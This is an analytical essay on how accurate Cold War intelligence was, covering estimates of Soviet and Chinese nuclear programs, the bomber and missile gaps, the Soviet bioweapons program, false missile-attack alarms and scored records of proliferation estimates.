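Americans who had overrated German science later underrated Soviet science. Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and President Truman thought it never would, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. The intelligence agencies expected one sooner. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they called mid-1950 a "remotely possible" date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most probable. One of the few things they had heard was that, in the summer of 1947, the Soviet leadership was unhappy with the lack of progress.

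A CIA history records that analysts hedged these judgments heavily and described one long-range estimate as "at best educated guesswork". But their estimated dates for the first Soviet bomb hardly changed. A report of 24 August 1949 repeated them, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. In *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, Burr (2009) finds that three weeks after the test, CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the date.

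Groves had based his prediction partly on advice from American industrialists. In June 1945 a vice president of Union Carbide told a government committee that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion. The president of Westinghouse thought another enrichment method would take them at least three years, if they had German help. The president of DuPont, which had built the American plutonium reactors, estimated that a similar site would take them "at least four or five years", if they had the basic plans.

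Houghton treats this testimony as hubris and accuses Groves of mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival will do things the way one's own country did. But DuPont's president was nearly right, since the Soviet test took place a little over four years after the industrialists testified. Soviet spies had stolen American designs, though historians disagree about how much time this saved. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the plutonium came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk. A rival needs only one route to a bomb, so Groves should have paid most attention to the shortest estimates.

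Houghton blames the failure on the breakup of the centralized intelligence organization that Groves had run during the war. The reviewers are unconvinced. American teams could question German physicists because an army had captured the places where they worked, and centralizing intelligence would not have given them the same access to Soviet physicists. Nancy Gallagher adds that several scientists and diplomats had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. Their support for international control of atomic energy led officials to shut them out of the debate. Poor access explains why the agencies knew so little, and this exclusion helps explain why so few people in government questioned the date.

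The United States at least learned of the Soviet test quickly. Its system for detecting atomic explosions was already running about a year before the earliest date analysts expected a Soviet bomb. In early September 1949 aircraft picked up radioactive particles over the North Pacific. This was the system's 112th alert, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. The other 111 had natural causes, such as earthquakes, and laboratories could distinguish this one by analyzing the particles. On 9 September the CIA's director told Truman about "an abnormal radio-active contamination", in a report that Foreign Policy later published. Truman's defense secretary at first refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb, but Truman announced the test on 23 September.

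After this surprise, the agencies began to overestimate the Soviet threat. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs in August 1950, when the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons. That November, the agencies warned in a National Intelligence Estimate that Soviet leaders might deliberately provoke a general war when their relative strength peaked, around 1952.

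### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers faster than the United States. A few years later they believed the same about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Garthoff compares the forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

| Forecast | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, forecast in 1955–57 | 700 to 800 | No more than 150, plus 50 as tankers |
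| Refueling tankers by 1959, forecast in 1954 | 850 | About 70 |
| ICBMs by mid-1961, forecast in December 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| ICBMs by mid-1964, forecast in June 1961 | Up to 400 | 209 |
| ICBMs by mid-1965, Air Force forecast in June 1961 | Up to 1,150 | 209 |

The missile forecasts were upper limits, so the comparison makes them look somewhat worse than they were. But a limit of 500 was of little use when the true number was four.

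The bomber forecasts were based on little information about Soviet factories and a guess about how many bombers the Soviet military would want. Congress reacted in 1956 by giving the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for. That summer the United States began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union. CIA analysts used the photographs to work out how many bombers the factories could make, and by 1958 the predicted gap had disappeared.

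Until early 1957, the agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM that August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, the agencies moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and forecast a rapid buildup.

U.S. intelligence agencies also disagreed about a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence thought the tests had stopped because the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had problems. Either explanation would have led to about the same pause, so the pause could not settle the argument. Satellite photographs settled it in 1961 by showing that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of their bulky first ICBMs and were waiting for a better model.

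Garthoff blames the overestimate of Soviet missiles mainly on missing information and a habit of assuming the worst, which analysts considered prudent. Competition for money among the services may also have played a part. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy gave the lowest and were closest to the truth, but their rivalry with the Air Force over budgets may partly explain why their estimates were low. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. As president he learned that this "missile gap" did not exist, but he continued to expand the American missile force.

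These two famous errors make the agencies look more alarmist than they were. Garthoff also lists lesser mistakes from the 1950s. The agencies overestimated Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers, fighters and the early atomic stockpile, but underestimated military spending, medium bombers and uranium production. They underestimated Soviet military manpower early in the decade and overestimated it at the end.

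### China's first atomic bomb

By late 1960 US agencies knew that China was working on a bomb, and they assumed its first test would use plutonium, as every other nuclear power's had. Their forecasts of the date were fairly good. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reports that in December 1960 the agencies thought 1963 most likely, though Air Force estimators warned of a test in late 1961. In July 1963 the agencies expected a test in 1964 or 1965. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

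The reasoning behind the dates was much worse, as Burr and Richelson (2000) show in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In March 1963 a U-2 photographed a plant at Baotou that made a uranium compound used in enrichment. Analysts mistook it for a plutonium reactor because it looked like a French one. The bomb's uranium came from a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which was producing weapons-grade material by mid-January 1964. American officials had thought the plant too small to do so.

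In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China, that could be ready within two months. CIA analysts still expected no test before the end of the year, because they believed the plant at Baotou could not have made enough plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that anyone would build such a tower without having a bomb to test. He had also read a report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told Mali's leader to expect a test in October. On 15 October the CIA's scientists dropped their plutonium objection and predicted a test within six to eight months. China tested the bomb the next day. Within four days, radioactive debris had shown that it used uranium.

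### Why the United States did not strike China

Kennedy considered attacking this program while knowing very little about it. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director in January 1963 that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, who sent the list, called overt military force "unrealistic" because China might not keep any promise it made under pressure. The chiefs thought force would work better with Soviet cooperation.

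In July Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested and argued that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

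Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the first detailed analysis by a civilian official of attacking China's nuclear program, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964). He estimated that an attack would stop China's production for four or five years at best. The United States could not be sure it had found every important site, and a more lasting effect would probably require destroying laboratories and killing scientists. He concluded that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks".

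On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than attack without provocation. Johnson and his advisers still hoped for joint action with Moscow, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either superpower. Johnson wanted to avoid a war with China as the Vietnam conflict grew, and he was running for election as the peace candidate. Burr and Richelson cannot say how much the election mattered.

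An attack based on what the United States believed would probably have failed to prevent the test. Robert Johnson listed the supposed reactor at Baotou and an "incomplete" plant at Lanzhou as the two known production sites. Saboteurs who destroyed only Baotou would have missed Lanzhou, the source of the bomb's uranium. Bombers that destroyed both plants in the summer of 1964 would have come too late, because China had made the bomb's nuclear components by April.

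Officials also disagreed about what China would do with a bomb. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, reports that analysts at the State Department and the RAND Corporation expected China to stay cautious, while a Pentagon office warned of 100 million American deaths in a conflict by 1980. The cautious forecasts proved far more accurate, although Chinese troops did ambush a Soviet border patrol in 1969. The Soviet Union, which had twice declined to discuss a strike with the Americans, then threatened one of its own.

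### The Soviet biological weapons program

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and Britain in signing a treaty that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that seemed to make vaccines and other medicines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

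In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. US agencies suspected what had happened, and in 1980 the US government said publicly that the Soviet Union might have broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found plausible. This was only a partial miss, because the agencies suspected that a program existed but badly underestimated its size. Satellites were little help, because a factory that grows anthrax can look like one that makes vaccines.

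Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the program. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. That year Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk, where they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Some Soviet officials were making the opposite mistake. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the United States was also cheating until he toured its former weapons sites in December 1991. Alibek, who defected in 1992, had reason to make his past work sound defensive, and other experts dispute some of his claims. But if many of his colleagues shared this belief, the false positive helped sustain the Soviet program that U.S. intelligence was missing.

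### What corrected the errors

These six cases cannot show how often governments make such mistakes, because historians remember them largely for the mistakes. Calculating an error rate would require estimates chosen without regard to how they turned out. We can still use the cases to compare how governments discovered the truth.

| Error | What corrected it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Germany was racing for a bomb | Captured papers and scientists | More than 2 years after the German army gave up |
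| No Soviet bomb until about 1953 | Debris from the test | 25 days from the test to Truman's announcement |
| Bomber gap | U-2 photographs | About 3 years |
| Missile gap | Satellite photographs | Almost 4 years |
| China would use plutonium | Debris from the test | Almost 4 years, but 4 days after the test |
| Soviet biological program was small or absent | A defector | 17 years after the treaty |

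Each time, governments corrected their estimates mainly because of new evidence, even though someone had usually been right already. Some scientists had foreseen the Soviet bomb, Army and Navy intelligence had more accurate missile estimates, and Whiting understood what the tower at Lop Nur meant. Their governments had no reliable way to tell them apart from the people who were wrong.

The delay depended largely on how much of the weapon an outsider could see. Analysts could count bombers and missiles once planes and satellites could photograph them, but they needed an insider to explain what Biopreparat was doing inside its facilities. An atomic test gave the quickest and clearest evidence, but by then the rival already had a working bomb and it was too late for a strike to prevent one.

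## How often did Cold War warning systems report attacks that were not happening?

Officers who watched for a Soviet missile attack usually knew within minutes whether an alarm was false, while analysts who misjudged the Soviet and Chinese bombs waited years to learn the truth. The officers also handled enough alarms that outsiders can count them.

An early false alarm came on 5 October 1960, when a radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles on their way to North America. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) adds that the system rated the attack 99.9 percent certain.

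### How the United States watched for missiles

By the late 1970s the United States relied on satellites, which detected the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars, which then tracked the missile. Something that triggers a false alarm in a heat sensor is unlikely to trigger one in a radar at the same moment, so officers could check one against the other. They had little time to do so, because an ICBM from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

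The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command under a mountain in Colorado, analyzed the data. It sent the results to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's command center and its backup. The satellites and the main submarine-watching radars also sent their data directly to all four command posts, so officers at the other three could compare NORAD's analysis with the original data.

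*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes how the United States assessed alarms in up to three stages. Duty officers first held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order measures to protect US forces. The last stage was a "missile attack conference", which included the president.

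### How many alarms, and how many escalated?

The two senators published counts for the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980. The last column gives each step's share of the alarms that officers thought might be threats.

| Conference | Number | Share of possible threats |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 | |
| Missile display, possible threat | 147 | 100% |
| Threat assessment | 4 | 2.7% |
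| Missile attack | 0 | 0% |

Officers therefore had to evaluate a possible attack about every four days, and senior commanders joined in about every four and a half months. Most of the routine conferences dealt with harmless heat sources or sensor adjustments. Including all the routine conferences in the total lowers the share that escalated to 0.1 percent.

All 147 reports of a possible attack were false, because the Soviet Union never attacked. Since there were no real attacks to detect, we can infer little about the sensors' quality from the fact that every report was false.

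Official records differ on whether there was a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, lists one, which would raise the share to 3.4 percent. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that officers dealt with the alarm without a conference.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) contains the longest published series, which covers 1977 to 1983. There were between 43 and 255 display conferences about possible threats each year, 999 in total. Six of the 999 alarms (0.6 percent) escalated to threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years and none in the other four.

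That count is too low. On 21 June 1978 the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference that lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found a computer error at a radar site. In *Daily Report Item* (1978), William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, called it the third such conference that year, but the published series allows at most two. With at least seven conferences the share is still only 0.7 percent, but even a count of formal meetings can miss some.

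The annual number of display conferences rose sharply over the period. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985) attributes the apparent increase in alarms to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to hold a conference. None of these means the system was getting less reliable.

*Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* gives a much higher figure, 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984. This is almost certainly the number of display conferences, since there were 999 through 1983 and the remaining 153 is a plausible number for 1984. NORAD did not regard these conferences as false alarms, and duty officers settled nearly all of them without involving anyone senior. People can therefore honestly report either a thousand false alarms or half a dozen for roughly the same years, depending on whether they count display conferences.

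The four alarms that escalated in 1979 and 1980 had three kinds of cause. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon called Odom at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use his remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980, the sensors correctly detected four missiles that a Soviet submarine crew had fired for training. One seemed at first to be heading for an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The other two alarms started in NORAD's computers.

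### The 1979 test data

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a simulated attack that had somehow got into the live warning display.

NORAD launched ten fighters, and the emergency command plane meant for the president took off without him. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Some later accounts describe a more dangerous response. The Arms Control Association, for example, writes that US bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had reason to play down the incident, but his memo was top secret and he wrote it within two weeks.

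According to his account, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches. The radars showed nothing either. Brown said it took under six minutes to conclude firmly that the alarm was false, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

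The cause took longer to investigate and remains partly unknown. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and UPI (2019) blames a lieutenant colonel who used the wrong machine. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander could not reproduce the failure or say whether a person or a computer had caused it, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer and been refused for lack of money. After the incident, the government spent $16 million on a separate test center.

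The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser who thought the reply insulting, warned his own side that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and said the complacency about them disturbed him.

### The 1980 chip failure

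At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed ICBMs. Soon the Pentagon's screens also showed missiles, but in different numbers.

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to confirm that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

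Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that officers recognized the alarm as false within two to three minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the supposed attack followed no sensible pattern. The whole incident lasted about 30 minutes. The duty officer at the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. This still triggered standard precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. So an alarm that escalated was not necessarily more convincing than the others.

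The same fault had caused a six-second alarm on 28 May, which officers immediately dismissed. After 3 June, NORAD changed its software to detect the error if it happened again. It then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missile warnings reappeared. The new software did not immediately identify the error, according to the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and bomber crews started their engines again.

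One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom reported that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes supports that date. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., so the Arms Control Association's date of 3 June 1980 fits a 3 a.m. call much better.

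### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of an American ICBM, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control center near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

Petrov could not check as thoroughly as the Americans had, because Soviet radars could not detect missiles until later in their flight. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. By his own account, he was not sure the alarm was false until 23 minutes later, when nothing had landed. There is no public evidence that Soviet forces went on alert. His reasoning was good, but it would have failed if the United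 States had opened an attack with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders.

Petrov did not control any missiles, and Soviet leaders would still have had to decide what to do, which people often overlook when they say he prevented a nuclear war single-handedly. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett and colleagues treats the incident as roughly equal to an American threat assessment conference that went no further. But the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and its leaders might have been readier than usual to believe a warning.

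### Able Archer 83

That November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to rehearse its procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union increased its intelligence flights and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. No sensor reported a launch, so this was not a false alert. The dispute is about whether Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

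American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board with access to secret intelligence disagreed in 1990, writing that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" (quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). More recently, some historians, including Simon Miles, have argued that Moscow knew it was watching an exercise and never seriously expected an attack.

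Heightened readiness does little to settle this, because a cautious military might take the same steps without believing that war was coming. The evidence that parts of the Soviet military and intelligence services were nervous is stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders thought they were about to be attacked. If the board was right, however, Moscow saw a threat that did not exist, and Washington failed to see how frightened Moscow was. Officers had dismissed the 1979 alarm in minutes, but after forty years researchers have still not established what Soviet leaders believed.

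### Did the safeguards work?

Brown thought the 1979 incident was reassuring on the whole because "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater judged that the June 1980 alarms never brought the United States close to nuclear war. People had recognized that the computers were producing bad data. Starting bomber engines was a small precaution that crews could reverse in minutes, and an attack would have required many more steps.

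Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, drew nearly the opposite lesson in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He treated the alarms as "normal accidents", which complicated systems eventually produce because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. He thought officials learned too little because they preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than admit that the design was at fault. He also argued that the alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

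The events of 1980 fit Sagan's argument well. After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that the possibility of another such incident "has been eliminated", but seven months later a different fault produced a similar false alarm. That fault turned a message meant to check the system's safety into a false warning, and the attempt to diagnose it caused another alarm. If Gates's story is about June 1980, the president's national security adviser was also preparing to recommend retaliation over an alarm that the command posts had rejected within minutes. The repairs helped with the particular faults, but GAO found in 1985 that NORAD's false events had not stopped.

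Brown's claim in June 1980 that there was "no chance" of an irreversible mistake was much too strong. Even if officers had a 10 percent chance of badly mishandling each alarm that reached a threat assessment conference, they would still have had a 48 percent chance of getting through all seven known conferences without a disaster.

The safeguards were also weaker in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear expert Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. During a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat a broken sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have disabled it. The two-of-three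 rule gave up much of the protection that independent sensors provided, although it is reasonable to take a warning more seriously when war seems likely.

Hart and Goldwater also worried about missing a real attack. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had rejected the June data, and asked whether the same officers would recognize an attack that came after a burst of false signals.

### A model of inadvertent nuclear war

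In a 2013 article, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack. They multiplied the frequency of serious false alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the country's leaders and the chance that the leaders then launch. They did this separately for calm periods and crises and added the results. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times, drawing a value for each from a range.

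| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences, each country | 43 to 255 a year | US counts, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences, each country | 0 or 2 a year | US counts, 1977–83 |
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
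| Chance that leaders launch, calm period | 33% on average | One case without a launch |
| Chance that leaders launch, crisis | 50% on average | No cases |

The single case is from 1995, when Russian officers thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be an American submarine-launched missile. The alarm reached Russia's leaders, who did not launch. If every probability of launching, *p*, from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely beforehand, the average is one half. After one alarm without a launch, the probability density becomes 2(1 − *p*) and the average falls to one third. These two inputs therefore mostly reflect ignorance, though the result depends heavily on them.

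The model also assumes that in a crisis an ordinary alarm becomes dangerous if nobody can explain it in time. If alarms take *y* minutes on average to resolve and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is *e*^(−*w*/*y*). American leaders would have about 20 minutes to decide in a supposed ICBM attack, so if alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, 0.3 percent would still be unexplained at the deadline. In a supposed submarine attack, leaders would have about three and a quarter minutes, and 40 percent would still be unexplained. At the average American rate, between 5 and 12 alarms would need checking during a crisis of 13 to 30 days.

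The model gives an average probability of 2 percent a year and a median of 0.9 percent. Its 90 percent range runs from 0.02 to 7 percent, a factor of 350. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 percent and the range becomes 0.001 to 5 percent.

The absence of a launch gives some reason to doubt the top of the range. The model assumes that warning systems and launch procedures stayed much the same for 37 years. If the annual risk had been 7 percent, the chance of getting through those years without a launch would have been about 7 percent. With an annual risk of 2 percent, it would have been 47 percent, so the absence of a war barely counts against the average estimate.

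The model is more useful for comparing precautions than for predicting war. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, its median estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because officers would have more time to check warnings. In Marsh's earlier model, accidental war was not very probable if the United States waited for both satellites and radars to confirm an attack, but significantly more likely if it acted on less evidence.

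### Why these rates do not carry over to weapons programs

The accuracy of judgments about whether a rival has a weapons program has to be measured from scored records of such judgments, not from the 2.7 percent of alarms that escalated or the zero that led to war. NORAD's officers handled more than a hundred possible threats a year and soon learned whether each was real. They could also check whether they were missing real launches, because the Soviet Union regularly tested missiles. A government may make only a few important judgments about a rival's program in a decade and wait decades more to find out whether they were right.

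The methods that exposed false alarms are also harder to use on a program. Radar could show that there was no missile where a satellite had reported one, but no second instrument could have shown that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for rockets. Several agencies reading the same doubtful reports did not provide independent checks. Able Archer is the closest of these cases to judging a program, because it involved judging what a rival's leaders believed and intended.

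Each display conference had only a small chance of escalating, yet four of them drew in senior commanders over 18 months. A government that kept reassessing foreign AI labs would likewise have a higher chance of at least one false alarm than the error rate of a single assessment suggests. Unlike NORAD, it could spend weeks seeking an inspection or a new source before taking any irreversible action.

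## What do scored records of intelligence estimates show?

Whenever Abbot Smith of the CIA lectured on National Intelligence Estimates, someone asked him what the agencies' score was. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith admitted that his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing". Scoring estimates is hard because the scorer has to decide what counts as one judgment, what a word like "might" means as a prediction, and when to check the result. Researchers who have scored estimates since then have reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other.

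### Who wanted the bomb?

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2021) scored 199 US judgments about which foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons, taken from National Intelligence Estimates written between 1957 and 1966. Miller converted the wording of the judgments into probabilities. He counted a judgment as correct if it gave an event better than even odds and the event happened within the stated period, usually ten years, or if it gave worse than even odds and the event did not happen. He used a published list of the countries that pursued nuclear weapons to determine what had happened. By this rule, 156 of the 199 judgments, or 78 percent, were correct.

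The agencies did far worse at predicting proliferation in the 1950s than in the 1960s. Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* reports the number of predictions of each kind and the percentage that were right, from which we can calculate how many were right.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted proliferation, right | 14 | 43 | 57 |
| Predicted proliferation, wrong | 18 | 8 | 26 |
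| Predicted restraint, right | 7 | 92 | 99 |
| Predicted restraint, wrong | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| All judgments | 43 | 156 | 199 |
| Share right | 49% | 87% | 78% |

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires regrouping these counts by what happened. In 1957–58, proliferation followed in 18 cases, of which the agencies had predicted 14 and missed 4. It did not follow in the other 25, but the agencies had predicted it in 18 of those. They therefore predicted proliferation in 78 percent of the cases where it followed (14/18) and 72 percent of the cases where it did not (18/25). The likelihood ratio is 78 divided by 72, or about 1.1, so a warning from the agencies in those years barely raised the odds of proliferation.

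For 1960–66, the same calculation gives 77 percent (43/56) and 8 percent (8/100), a ratio of 9.6. Pooling both periods gives 77 percent (57/74) and 21 percent (26/125), a ratio of 3.7. The pooled ratio describes neither period well because their records are very different.

The agencies caught about the same share of real cases in both periods, but their false alarms fell by a factor of nine. If they had only become more reluctant to raise the alarm, they should also have missed more real cases. So either they got better at telling real cases from false ones, or the questions got easier.

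If all the judgments were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals for these ratios would be about 0.8 to 1.5 for the early period and about 5 to 19 for the later one. The true uncertainty is larger because the agencies repeatedly assessed the same countries, so their judgments were not independent.

Of the later warnings, 84 percent (43 of 51) were right. That share also depends on the base rate, since proliferation followed in 36 percent of the cases the agencies judged in that period. If only 10 percent of countries were seeking a bomb, a warning with a ratio of 9.6 would raise the odds from 1:9 to 9.6:9, a 52 percent chance. With the pooled ratio of 3.7, the chance would be 29 percent.

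Miller's appendix also sorts 194 of the judgments by how sure the agencies were. The table shows how many times the event happened at each of the most common levels of certainty.

| Probability the agencies gave | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |
| 95% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 75% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
| 20% | 0 of 3 | 4 of 25 |
| 0% | 0 of 1 | 3 of 35 |

When the agencies were certain that something would happen, they were right 43 percent of the time in the 1950s and 94 percent of the time in the 1960s. In the 1960s, events they judged 75 percent likely happened almost exactly that often, but three of the 35 events they ruled out completely also happened.

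### Why did the judgments improve?

Miller thinks the agencies learned from their mistakes. In the 1950s they had wrongly expected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany to seek nuclear weapons, each at least twice. In 1960 the CIA wrote a "validity study" of its 1958 estimate, and that year's judgments were 92 percent correct.

He considers several other explanations for the improvement. President Kennedy cared more about proliferation than Eisenhower had, but the improvement came before he took office. American spy satellites began flying in 1959, but their targets included China, India and Israel rather than the European allies and Japan, where the agencies' estimates had improved most. Satellite photographs also cannot show what a government intends. The board that supervised the estimates lost five of its 13 members between 1957 and 1958, but seems to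 have changed little by 1960.

Learning is a plausible explanation, but these 199 judgments are weaker evidence for it than 199 independent ones would be. The comparison is between estimates from two early years and five later ones, and once the agencies had changed their minds about a country such as Sweden or Canada, each repetition of the new judgment could count as another correct one. The improvement lasted. Miller scored a similar estimate from 1974 and found 89 percent of its judgments correct.

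He also checked whether the agencies had been right for good reasons. In the case of West Germany in the 1960s, they mostly had been. They saw that doubts about American protection would tempt the Germans to consider a bomb and that fear of the Soviet reaction would hold them back. But they probably gave too much weight to treaties, and at first they overlooked American opposition.

### How far along were the programs?

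Other researchers have scored how well the agencies judged a program's progress. Montgomery and Mount's conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006) covers 16 of the 25 states that they believed had tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated these states' programs much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. Geoff Koch reports overestimates in nine of 16 cases, or 56 percent, in *Weapons grade*, an alumni magazine's profile of Montgomery.

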